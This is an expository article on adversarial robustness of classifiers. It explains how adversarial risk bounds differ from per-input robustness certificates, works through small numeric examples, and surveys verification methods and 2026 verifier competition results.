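# Adversarial risk bounds and per-input robustness certificates: what each guarantees and how to tell them apart

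## Two guarantees: one input and the average input

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learned their behaviour from examples. Around 2013 two groups of researchers independently noticed that someone can change a network's label by altering the input so slightly that no human would notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring pattern over the decade that followed. One team would publish a defence and show that it held against the attacks then known, and another team would weaken it with a stronger or merely better-tuned attack.

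A robustness guarantee is meant to end that cycle, because it covers every change up to a stated size, including those from attacks nobody has thought of yet. The term is used for two different statements. The first is that no allowed change to one particular input, such as a photograph, alters the classifier's answer. The second is that an attacker can make the classifier go wrong on at most a stated share of a whole population of inputs. The same experiment on the same network can produce both guarantees, and they are easy to confuse.

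### Inputs, labels and the attacker

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its true label, and $f$ the classifier, so that $f(x)$ is the label it returns. Some inputs turn up more often than others (a traffic camera films many cars and few horses), and the data distribution $D$ specifies how often each pair of input and label occurs. Nobody knows $D$ for a real task, so people work from a sample. They nearly always assume independent sampling, meaning that each pair comes from $D$ and no draw influences another. The benchmark *PRBench* (2025) makes this assumption, as does most of the theory. A thousand photographs taken at random moments nearly satisfy it, unlike a thousand consecutive frames of one video.

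Next comes the attacker. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the first step of any guarantee to write down, for each input, the set of changes that the attacker may make. This is the perturbation set, and the usual choice is everything within some distance $r$ of the input:

$$B_r(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\| \le r\}.$$

For images, the distance is often the largest change to any single pixel, so the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than $r$. This distance is used as much for convenience as for how well it describes real attackers. appliedAI, a German institute, points out in a review of certification methods that a sticker on a road sign falls outside the set because it changes a few pixels by much more than $r$.

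The adversarial loss of an input is 1 if some allowed change makes the classifier disagree with the input's true label, and 0 otherwise. The adversarial risk is the average of that loss over the data distribution, which is the same thing as a probability:

$$R_r(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\text{there is an } x' \in B_r(x) \text{ with } f(x') \ne y\big].$$

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial risk for any loss function, as the expected value of the worst loss the attacker can cause. With $r = 0$ the attacker cannot change the input, and the formula gives the ordinary error rate.

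A certificate is a proof, for one particular $x$, that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in B_r(x).$$

The true label $y$ appears in the formula for risk but not in the formula for the certificate.

### A classifier on a line

A small example shows the difference. Inputs are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The true label is 1 above 0.5 and 0 below, but the classifier returns 1 only above 0.6. The attacker may move an input by up to 0.05 in either direction.

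| Inputs | Share | True label | Classifier returns | Same answer within 0.05? | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.55 | 5% | 1 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| 0.55 to 0.6 | 5% | 1 | 0 | no | 1 |
| 0.6 to 0.65 | 5% | 1 | 1 | no | 1 |
| 0.65 to 1 | 35% | 1 | 1 | yes | 0 |

The classifier is wrong between 0.5 and 0.6, so its ordinary error is 10%. The adversarial loss is 1 from 0.5 to 0.65, so its adversarial risk is 15%. The extra five percentage points come from inputs between 0.6 and 0.65, which the classifier gets right unless an attacker shifts them. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) showed that adversarial risk always equals the ordinary error plus a boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within the attacker's reach of its decision boundary.

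The classifier's answer changes only at 0.6, so every input more than 0.05 away from that point has a certificate. These inputs make up 90% of the total, a share called the certified ratio. The classifier gets some of them wrong. The certified accuracy is the share of all inputs that have a certificate and are classified correctly, which is 85%.

At input 0.8, the classifier correctly returns 1, and the nearest input with a different answer is 0.2 away, so the certificate holds by a wide margin. At 0.62 it also correctly returns 1, but an attacker can change the answer to 0 by moving the input to 0.58, so no sound method can issue a certificate. At 0.53 the classifier returns 0, as it does for every input from 0.48 to 0.58, so the certificate is valid even though the answer is wrong.

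### A constant answer and a correct answer

The input at 0.53 illustrates a general limitation of certificates. Brau and colleagues explain that a certificate shows a prediction to be stable, so if the model is confidently wrong at an input, the certificate only guarantees that it stays wrong nearby. To certify correctness, a method would need the true label at the time of use, which would make the classifier unnecessary.

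Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the extreme case of a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class. It has a certificate at every input but is useless. Zhang and colleagues give figures for a similar case. Their inputs are again uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, but the true label alternates between stripes, each as wide as the attacker's reach. A classifier that always returns "positive" has an error of 50% with or without an attacker. A classifier that gets every input right has an ordinary error of 0% but an adversarial risk of 100%, since the attacker can always push an input into the next stripe. The constant classifier is therefore perfect by the measure of constancy and also has a lower adversarial risk than the correct one.

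That last result looks like a flaw in the definition of risk, and it partly is. When the attacker moves an input into the next stripe, the true label changes too, and the classifier that follows it is right about the new input. Adversarial risk still counts this as a failure, because it compares the answer with the label of the original. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use, which differ in what they compare the classifier's answer on the altered input with:

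- the classifier's answer on the original input, which gives a risk of 10% in the one-dimensional example;
- the true label of the original input, which gives 15%;
- the true label of the altered input, which gives 20%, since an attacker can push anything between 0.45 and 0.65 into the stretch where the classifier is wrong.

The three versions give the same result when the classifier is right on the original input and no allowed change alters the true label. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the 20% version because it is the only one in which a successful attack always causes a real mistake. Most of the literature uses the 15% version, which is what "adversarial risk" means from here on. The thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the practical reason that a dataset contains the label of each original input, while the 20% version also needs the true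 label of every altered input, which nobody has.

This convenience has a drawback, which the one-dimensional example shows. With its threshold moved to 0.5, the classifier makes no mistakes on unperturbed inputs, but its adversarial risk is still 10%. No classifier can do better. Each input between 0.4 and 0.5 can be paired with the input 0.1 higher, such as 0.47 with 0.57. The two have different true labels, but the attacker can move both to their midpoint, 0.52 in this case, where any label the classifier returns is wrong for one of them. These pairs cover a fifth of all inputs, so the attacker can cause errors on at least a tenth.

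Whether this matters in practice depends on how large a change the attacker may make. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested a network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) with a certified accuracy of 87% when every pixel may change by up to 0.4 of the brightness range. They altered 100 test digits within that limit, once with an automated procedure and once by hand, trying to turn each digit into a different one. They then asked people which digit each altered image showed. For 88% of the handmade images, people agreed on a new digit. The network agreed with people on only 12% of the handmade images and 60% of the automated ones. The certificates still hold, because they guarantee only that the network's answer stays the same, even if the true digit changes. The same thing happens in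 the example on the line. The classifier correctly answers 0 at 0.48, with a valid certificate. If the input moves to 0.53, the answer stays 0 but the true label becomes 1.

A limit of 0.4 is very large, and at the time MNIST was the only image dataset on which networks withstood changes of about that size. Tramèr and colleagues expected the same conflict to appear on other tasks once networks became robust enough. The concern is mostly theoretical for small changes, but a larger certified radius is an improvement only if the true label stays the same everywhere within it.

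### When the certificate is missing

So far the example has assumed a perfect certifier, one that issues a certificate whenever the answer is constant. Most real certifiers miss some of these cases. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) treats a certificate as a yes-or-no function of the input that is sound but not complete. A yes means that the prediction cannot change within the radius. If the result is no, the input may be vulnerable, or the method may have failed to find a proof.

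Suppose a certifier for the classifier on the line can prove only half of the true distance to the threshold. It then certifies a radius of 0.05 only for inputs at least 0.1 away from the threshold at 0.6. These inputs, below 0.5 or above 0.7, make up 80% of the total, and the classifier labels all of them correctly. The certified risk, which is the probability that an input is misclassified or has no certificate, is therefore 20%, while the true adversarial risk is still 15%. A weak certifier can overestimate the adversarial risk but not underestimate it, so certified risk is an upper bound.

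Attacks err in the other direction, by underestimating adversarial risk. An attacker who only pushes inputs upwards finds no failures beyond the 10% that were wrong from the start, and reporting that figure as the adversarial risk would understate it by five points. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit network that kept an accuracy of more than 89% against the strongest attacks they tried. Its failures on nearly 11% of test digits give a lower bound on the risk, which a stronger attack could raise. The upper bound from a certificate can be just as uninformative. appliedAI describes an early certification method that, on networks trained to resist attacks, could certify fewer than 10% of inputs even for very small changes, which leaves a certified risk above 90%.

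Robustness and certifiability are thus separate properties, as Brau and colleagues stress. A network may be hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it. Conversely, a linear classifier is easy to certify because an exact formula gives the distance from an input to its decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

### What a confidence level refers to

In the example, the data distribution is known, so the risk is exactly 15%. In practice, an auditor has to estimate it from a sample. Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 inputs independently and finds an adversarial loss of 1 on 150 of them. Another 1,000 inputs might have given 139 or 162. Hoeffding's inequality bounds this sampling error. For $n$ independent draws of a quantity between 0 and 1, the chance that their average misses the true value by $t$ or more is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $t = 0.05$, this is about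 1.3%, so the auditor can report a risk between 10% and 20% with a confidence level of at least 98.6%.

The confidence level describes the sampling procedure, not the share of inputs that are safe. If many auditors each drew their own 1,000 inputs, at least 98.6% of them would report an interval that contains the true risk. In "Adversarial risk below 20%, with confidence 98.6%", the 20% refers to a share of inputs and the 98.6% to a share of samples, each made up of 1,000 inputs. The 98.6% has no basis if the inputs were not drawn independently.

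Other guarantees hold with a probability taken over other random draws. *Does Order Matter* (2026), which studies how well robustness carries over from training data to new data, states a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training sample. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) certifies a classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of one input, and its probability is over the noise. A 99.9% confidence level therefore means something different in each paper.

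### Which guarantee a number supports

The certificate for an input guarantees that the classifier returns the same label after any change of size 0.05 or less to that input. A bound on adversarial risk guarantees that an attacker limited to changes of size 0.05 can cause a wrong label on at most 15% of the inputs that the data distribution produces.

Whether a figure supports a certificate or a bound on the average risk depends on whether it describes a single input or a whole test set. A certified radius of 0.2 at the input 0.8 supports the certificate there but gives no information about the input 0.62. Certified accuracy describes a whole test set, and subtracting it from 100% estimates an upper bound on the average risk, subject to sampling error. The 87% on handwritten digits gives an estimate of 13%, and the 49% that Cohen and colleagues reached on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs,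 gives 51%. The 49% gives no information about any particular new photograph, so someone who wants a guarantee for that photograph has to run the certifier on it.

The certified ratio is an average, so it doesn't guarantee robustness for any particular input. It also doesn't use the true labels, so it doesn't bound the adversarial risk. In the example, the certified ratio is 90%, which leaves 10% of inputs uncertified, but the true adversarial risk is 15%. The other five percentage points come from inputs between 0.5 and 0.55, where the classifier has a valid certificate for the wrong answer.

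## Writing a robustness claim so that it has one meaning

"This classifier is 95% robust at radius 0.05" could mean that 95% of inputs have a certificate, or that 95% have a certificate and the right label. It could also mean that an attacker can cause errors on at most 5% of inputs, or that the certificate for one input holds with 95% confidence. A claim has one meaning once its writer has filled in six fields:

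- the classifier: the exact function that returns the label, with any random steps it takes at the time of use;
- the perturbations: the changes the attacker may make;
- the event: the answer stays the same, or it stays the same and is correct;
- the inputs: one named input, the average input from a distribution, or every input;
- the probability: the random draw it refers to, which may be nothing, the smoothing noise, the test sample, the training sample, a calibration sample (examples held back for setting a threshold) or the next input to arrive;
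- the confidence: how large that probability is.

The table shows the form filled in twice, with illustrative numbers. The certificate is the kind that Cohen and colleagues compute from a majority vote over noisy copies of an input. The risk bound is based on a theorem in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024), which bounds adversarial risk using only training data.

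| Field | A certificate | A risk bound |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Majority vote of one trained network over noisy copies of the input | The same kind of vote, by a network whose weights come from a random draw |
| Perturbations | Any change of Euclidean length up to 0.5 | Any change of Euclidean length below 0.5 |
| Event | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same and is correct, except on at most 40% of inputs |
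| Inputs | This photograph | The average input from the distribution behind the training data |
| Probability | Over the smoothing noise drawn for this photograph | Over the training sample, the networks drawn and the smoothing noise |
| Confidence | 99.9% | 97% |

The classifier field matters because neither claim covers an ordinary network. The certificate applies to the result of the vote, and the underlying network may change its own answer well within the radius. The risk bound limits the average risk over random networks as well as over inputs. Its 97% confidence allows a 1% chance of failure each for an unlucky training sample, the finite number of networks drawn and the noise.

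Two claims can also have the same percentage but differ in the probability field. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of labels instead of a single one, uses a calibration sample to decide how large the set must be. Suppose a user asks for a 5% error rate, where an error is a set without the true label. The method achieves this rate over the random draw of both the calibration sample and the next input. After the calibration sample is drawn, the error rate on new inputs is a fixed number that may exceed 5%. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) bounds it at 8.9% for 1,000 calibration examples, with 95% confidence over the draw of those examples.

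A probability estimated from a test set applies to a randomly drawn input. Once a particular photograph has been chosen, it is no longer random, so it is a mistake to write "This photograph is safe with 95% probability" based on that estimate.

### What counts as a successful attack

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, found no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk. Most of the disagreement that affects an audit concerns the event, as with the three definitions that gave 10%, 15% and 20% for the classifier on the line. With $c(x)$ for the true label of $x$, they are, in that order:

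- prediction-change risk is the probability that some $x' \in B_r(x)$ has $f(x') \ne f(x)$;
- corrupted-instance risk is the probability that some $x' \in B_r(x)$ has $f(x') \ne c(x)$;
- error-region risk is the probability that some $x' \in B_r(x)$ has $f(x') \ne c(x')$.

These names come from Diochnos and colleagues. Other papers, such as *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), use "constant-in-the-ball" for the corrupted-instance version and "exact-in-the-ball" for the error-region version. Here, "adversarial risk" without a qualifier still means corrupted-instance risk.

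In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), Suggala, Prasad and colleagues proposed a stricter rule. An attack counts only if the classifier was right on the original input, the change doesn't alter the true label, and the classifier is wrong on the changed input. The true label comes from a reference classifier, which for photographs is human vision. Their risk therefore measures only the errors that the attacker adds.

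On the line from 0 to 1, with the true boundary at 0.5 and an attacker who can move an input by 0.05, the definitions give these values for three positions of the classifier's threshold:

| Threshold | Ordinary error | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Added errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 5% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 5% |

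Prediction-change risk is 10% in every row because it ignores the true labels. Corrupted-instance risk is also 10% for every threshold from 0.45 to 0.55, so it cannot distinguish a perfect classifier from one that mislabels 5% of inputs. Suggala and colleagues attribute the supposed conflict between accuracy and robustness to this feature of the usual definition. Under their definition, they prove that the most accurate classifier possible also minimises any weighted sum of ordinary error and adversarial risk. For the usual definition, they need the extra condition that the best classifier gives the same answer at every point the attacker can reach from an input. The example violates this condition because the classes touch at 0.5.

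The gap between definitions can be far larger than in the table. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs that are strings of independent random bits. Suppose that the true label is 1 when three particular bits are all 1, but the classifier returns 1 only when those three and 17 others are all 1. It is wrong on about an eighth of inputs. If the attacker may flip four bits, the prediction-change risk is 0.6%, the corrupted-instance risk is 12.8% and the error-region risk is 100%. The prediction-change risk is low because the classifier almost always returns 0 and four flips rarely change that. The error-region risk is 100% because four flips can always produce a string whose true label is 1 but which the classifier labels 0.

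Two inequalities relate the three risks. If $f(x') \ne c(x)$, then either the classifier was already wrong at $x$ or its answer changed between $x$ and $x'$, so the corrupted-instance risk is at most the ordinary error plus the prediction-change risk. If $f(x') \ne c(x')$, then either $f(x') \ne c(x)$ or the true label changed between $x$ and $x'$, so the error-region risk is at most the corrupted-instance risk plus the share of inputs whose true label some allowed change can alter. For the threshold at 0.6, these inequalities give 15% ≤ 10% + 10% and 20% ≤ 15% + 10%. Anyone who wants to guarantee correct answers on the altered inputs has to estimate the share of inputs whose true label can change, and testing the classifier cannot provide that estimate.

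Papers also differ in how they model the attacker, who may pick the worst change for each input, follow a fixed or randomised rule, or shift the whole data distribution by at most $r$. Pydi and Jog worked out when these versions of corrupted-instance risk agree. Their concern is mostly mathematical rigour, and the choice of attacker rarely matters when testing a particular network.

### What follows from what

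Suppose every input the distribution can produce has a certificate at radius $r$ and is classified correctly. For any such input $x$ with label $y$, and any allowed perturbed version $x'$ of it, the certificate gives $f(x') = f(x)$ and the correct classification gives $f(x) = y$, so $f(x') = y$. The adversarial loss is therefore 0 at every input, so the adversarial risk is also 0.

If some labels are wrong, the same certificates make the adversarial risk equal to the ordinary error, because the attacker can neither cause nor correct a mistake. Zero adversarial risk is also impossible for many tasks. Pydi and Jog note that it requires the classes to lie at least $2r$ apart, which on the line would mean a gap of at least 0.1.

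A bound on adversarial risk, which is an average, does not by itself guarantee robustness at any particular input. Suppose a classifier has zero adversarial risk and its answer is then changed at a single point $x_0$. The adversarial loss becomes 1 at $x_0$ and at every input within $r$ of it, so the risk rises to $q$, the share of the population in that neighbourhood. Any bound $R \ge q$ still holds, although an attacker now succeeds at $x_0$. For photographs, $q$ is usually tiny because two photographs taken independently rarely agree closely at every pixel, so even a very small $R$ does not rule out a successful attack on a particular photograph. To rule out a failure at $x_0$, an auditor would also need to know something the bound does not include, which is that inputs are dense enough around $x_0$ for any failure there to affect more than a share $R$ of all inputs.

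A risk bound does limit the damage to a large group. Let $G$ be a group of inputs that makes up a share $p$ of the population. Failures inside $G$ are part of all failures, so

$$R \;\ge\; \Pr[\text{loss} = 1 \text{ and } x \in G] \;=\; p \cdot \Pr[\text{loss} = 1 \mid x \in G].$$

The adversarial risk within the group is therefore at most $\min(1, R/p)$. With a bound of 5%, it can be as high as:

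| Group's share of the population | Largest possible risk within the group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% or less | 100% |

These values are attainable because all the failures can fall in one group. On the line, inputs with true label 1 make up half the population and account for every failure, so their risk is 15%/0.5 = 30%. Vovk describes a predictor with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women, and remarks that both groups could be unhappy with the 5%.

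To keep the risk at or below 5% in every group that makes up a tenth of the population, the overall bound would have to be 0.5%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) applies the same arithmetic to prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain an unknown number such as a patient's change in blood pressure. It also shows that if a method must work for every distribution and every group above a given size, its intervals must be, on average, about as wide as those from demanding 99.5% coverage overall. Someone who cares about a few particular groups can do better by naming them in advance and drawing a test sample from each.

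### What computation and data can each establish

Whether the classifier's answer is constant around $x$ is a property of the function $f$, so someone who has the network's weights can in principle establish it by calculation, without labelled examples or a data distribution. Testing on random samples can miss a change in the answer. Suppose the classifier on the line also returned 0 at exactly 0.73 and nowhere else nearby. A random test would miss that point with probability 1, and the measured error would stay at 10%. But every input from 0.68 to 0.78 would lose its certificate, and the adversarial risk would rise from 15% to 25%.

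Calculations on the classifier $f$ alone cannot show that its answers are correct. Its answer at 0.53, for example, was certified but wrong. If the true boundary were at 0.6 instead of 0.5, that answer would be right, yet every calculation on $f$ would give the same result. Locating the true boundary requires labels.

A labelled test sample can support a bound on the error rate because it provides information about correctness on average. Without an assumption about the distribution, even a very large sample cannot support a claim of correctness for each new input separately.

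### Why correctness at each input needs an assumption

Vovk's proof concerns methods that learn from labelled examples and return a set of labels for a new input $x$. Such a method has 95% conditional coverage if, at each $x$ separately, the set contains the true label with probability at least 95%. The guarantee is distribution-free if it holds for every data distribution. Any method with both properties must include each possible label with probability at least 95% at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly, as every input does under a continuous distribution. With ten handwritten digits as the labels, the set at such an input contains at least 9.5 of them on average.

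*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) shows why with a short proof. The proof takes an input $x_0$ with probability zero and a second distribution that is identical except that the label at $x_0$ is picked uniformly at random from the whole list. The training examples will almost surely not include $x_0$, so the two distributions produce the same data with the same probabilities, and the method returns the same sets under both. Under the second distribution, the set at $x_0$ can contain the random label 95% of the time only if it contains, on average, 95% of all labels. The set must therefore be that large under the original distribution too, however clear the label at $x_0$ really is. A method could do just as well by ignoring the data and returning the full list 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

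An ordinary classifier returns one label. With $K$ possible labels, a distribution-free guarantee that this label is correct for a particular photograph can promise a probability of at most $1/K$. For ten digits that is 10%, no better than a random guess. "The answer for this photograph is correct with 95% probability" therefore cannot be a distribution-free claim. "Unchanged and correct" cannot be one either, because it also covers the unaltered photograph. A certificate that the answer is unchanged does not have this problem, because its truth does not depend on the photograph's true label.

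Several assumptions restore a useful guarantee. One is that inputs repeat. If a form has only a few yes-or-no boxes, each combination turns up many times, and Vovk notes that a method can then use only the past examples identical to the new one. Another is a specific model of the data. Tibshirani and colleagues point to ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, where the textbook 95% prediction interval has exactly 95% coverage at each input, though coverage may differ if the model is wrong. A weaker assumption is that the distribution of labels changes smoothly between neighbouring inputs. Barber and colleagues cite work that achieves conditional coverage this way, but only as the sample size goes to infinity.

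A guarantee can also stay distribution-free if it covers each group in a fixed list instead of every input. Vovk's version of conformal prediction does this by calibrating each group separately. Barber and colleagues examined how fine the groups can become, using the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a collection of groups can divide in every possible way. With $n$ labelled examples, useful intervals remain possible when this dimension is small compared with $n$ and no group is too rare. When it reaches about $2n$, the impossibility result applies again. Groups of the form "all inputs within some distance of a given point" are the natural way to describe inputs similar to a given one. Their VC dimension is one more than the number of coordinates, which is about 150,000 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so even 75,000 labelled photographs would be too few. The theorem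 covers numerical predictions and continuous inputs, so for image labels this is only a rough guide.

Robustness research often assumes that the true label stays the same within the attacker's reach. Under this assumption, a certificate of radius $r$ at an example the classifier labels correctly guarantees a correct answer for every input within $r$ of it, because neither the classifier's answer nor the true label changes there. The guarantee covers altered copies of labelled examples but hardly any new photographs, which almost never fall that close to an old one. The assumption is also less likely to hold as $r$ grows, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with altered digits.

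## Certifying one input by computation

Certifying a network's answer requires proving that no allowed change to the input alters it. Even a tiny perturbation set contains too many inputs for a computer to try one by one, so a program called a verifier calculates a lower bound on the margin that holds across the whole set. The margin is the score of the label the network returns for the original input minus the highest score of any other label. The answer can change only where the margin is zero or below, so a proof that the margin stays above zero throughout the set is a certificate.

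### Interval bounds by hand

Take a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of two units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2).$$

The function $\max(0, z)$ is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network returns label A if $h_1$ is larger and label B if $h_2$ is larger. At the input (1, 0.5), $h_1$ is 1.5 and $h_2$ is 0.5, so the network returns A with a margin of 1. The attacker may change each coordinate of the input by up to $r$.

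Interval bound propagation computes the lowest and highest values that each quantity can take, one layer at a time. The lowest value of $x_1 - x_2$, for example, comes from the lowest $x_1$ and the highest $x_2$.

| Quantity | $r = 0.2$ | $r = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| $x_2$ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1.1 to 1.9 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
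| $h_1$ | 1.1 to 1.9 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| $h_2$ | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 to 1.1 |
| Lower bound on the margin | 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 |

At radius 0.2 the margin cannot fall below 0.2, which proves that the answer stays A. At radius 0.3 the bound is negative, so the method fails to certify the input, although no attack exists. Every allowed input has positive $x_1$ and $x_2$, so $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds $x_1 - x_2$. The true worst margin is $1 - 2r$, or 0.4, while the interval bound is $1 - 4r$, or $-0.2$. The bound is too low because $h_1$ reaches its minimum at $x_1 = 0.7$ and $h_2$ reaches its maximum at $x_1 = 1.3$, and no single input has both values. In a deeper network the error grows, since each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide.

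### Margin divided by Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If $m$ is the margin and

$$|m(x') - m(x)| \le L\,\|x' - x\|$$

for all pairs of inputs, then an attacker who moves $x$ by $r$ can lower the margin by at most $Lr$. The answer therefore cannot change at any distance below $m(x)/L$.

In the example, the margin equals $2x_2$ wherever both hidden units are positive and changes no faster elsewhere, so $L = 2$. The certified radius is 1/2, which is also the true distance to the nearest change of answer. Finding the smallest valid $L$ is hard for a large network, so a common shortcut is to multiply together a bound for each layer. Here a change of $r$ in the inputs can move each hidden unit by $2r$, and the subtraction $h_1 - h_2$ can double that, which gives $L = 4$ and a certified radius of 1/4.

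The method is fast because, once $L is known, each certificate takes one run of the network and one division. But $L$ must bound the slope everywhere, so a steep region far from the input can weaken its certificate. The early method that certified fewer than 10% of inputs on attack-trained networks worked this way, by bounding the slope of the margin. As appliedAI explains, the bound became useful once researchers added it to the training objective, so that the network learned weights that were easier to certify. This training reduced accuracy on unaltered inputs.

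### Linear relaxation, branch and bound, and exact methods

Linear relaxation avoids the conflict over $x_1$ by bounding each hidden unit with a straight-line function of the inputs instead of a pair of numbers. At $r = 0.3$, $x_1 + x_2$ is always positive, so $h_1$ equals it exactly. The other sum, $x_1 - x_2$, runs from −0.1 to 1.1 and $h_2$ has a kink at zero. The line joining the two ends of that range lies on or above the kinked function:

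$$h_2 \le \tfrac{11}{12}\,(x_1 - x_2 + 0.1).$$

Substituting this into the margin gives

$$h_1 - h_2 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{12}x_1 + \tfrac{23}{12}x_2 - \tfrac{11}{120},$$

which is lowest at $x_1 = 0.7$, $x_2 = 0.2$, where it equals 0.35. That is a certificate at a radius where intervals failed. The same calculation works for any radius below about 0.417.

At $r = 0.45$ it gives −0.1, because the line now runs too far above the kink. Branch and bound avoids this by splitting the problem at the kink. Where $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$, the margin is exactly $2x_2$, which is at least 0.1. Where $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$, $h_2$ is zero and the margin is $x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 0.6. The margin is positive in both halves, so the answer holds at 0.45. With this one split, the method certifies every radius below 0.5. Beyond 0.5 it correctly fails, because the attacker can change the answer to B, for example by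 moving $x_2$ to −0.1 at $r = 0.6$.

Other exact methods hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer program describes each ReLU $h = \max(0, z)$, with $z$ known to lie between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, by an on-off variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le u\,a, \quad h \le z - l(1 - a).$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $h = z$, and setting $a = 0$ forces $h = 0$. The solver then minimises the margin. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes similar constraints, plus the condition that the answer changes, and either finds an input that satisfies them all or proves that none exists.

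In all these methods, each ReLU whose input can have either sign may need a split, so $n$ of them can lead to $2^n$ cases. The general problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm avoids very long running times in the worst case. Another option is a tighter relaxation, such as a semidefinite one, which keeps quadratic relations between the units. However, appliedAI notes that its running time with standard solvers grows with the sixth power of the number of units. Later work reduced the computation needed and handled networks with about 20,000 units and two million parameters.

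### Sound and complete verifiers

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines two desirable properties of verifiers. A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it proves everything that is true. Interval propagation is sound, but its failure at radius 0.3 showed that it is incomplete. An attack program that reports "robust" whenever its search finds nothing is complete but unsound. It never rejects a robust input, but it accepts vulnerable inputs whose weak points it missed.

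Branch and bound is complete if it can run for as long as it needs, but in practice it has a time limit and returns "unknown" when the limit expires. A certificate can therefore be missing because time ran out, because the bound was too loose, or because the input is vulnerable, and only a counterexample shows that it is vulnerable. According to appliedAI, when both attack and certification fail on an input, the attack tends to have almost succeeded. Such inputs are probably less safe than certified ones, even if nobody can break them.

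### The claim form for a computed certificate

Here is the form from the previous section, filled in for the hand calculation at radius 0.2:

| Field | Computed certificate |
|---|---|
| Classifier | The two-unit network, computed in exact arithmetic |
| Perturbations | A change of up to 0.2 in each coordinate |
| Event | The answer stays the same |
| Inputs | The input (1, 0.5) |
| Probability | None |
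| Confidence | Not applicable |

The last two rows distinguish this certificate from one based on randomized smoothing, which depends on random noise. This certificate is computed without randomness, so an unlucky draw cannot make it false.

Like any certificate, this one covers only its own input. The network also returns A at (1, 0.1), but the margin there is only 0.2. An attacker with the same allowance of 0.2 can move $x_2$ to −0.1 and change the answer to B.

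### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition is the best regular measure of progress. Its organisers run all tools on the same problems, using cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong result. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks.

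The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. Li (2023), in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, developed one of its components, which tightens the bounds with additional linear constraints. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems with no wrong results. Its makers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

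These are the winner's results on five of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

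The collision-avoidance problems once took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

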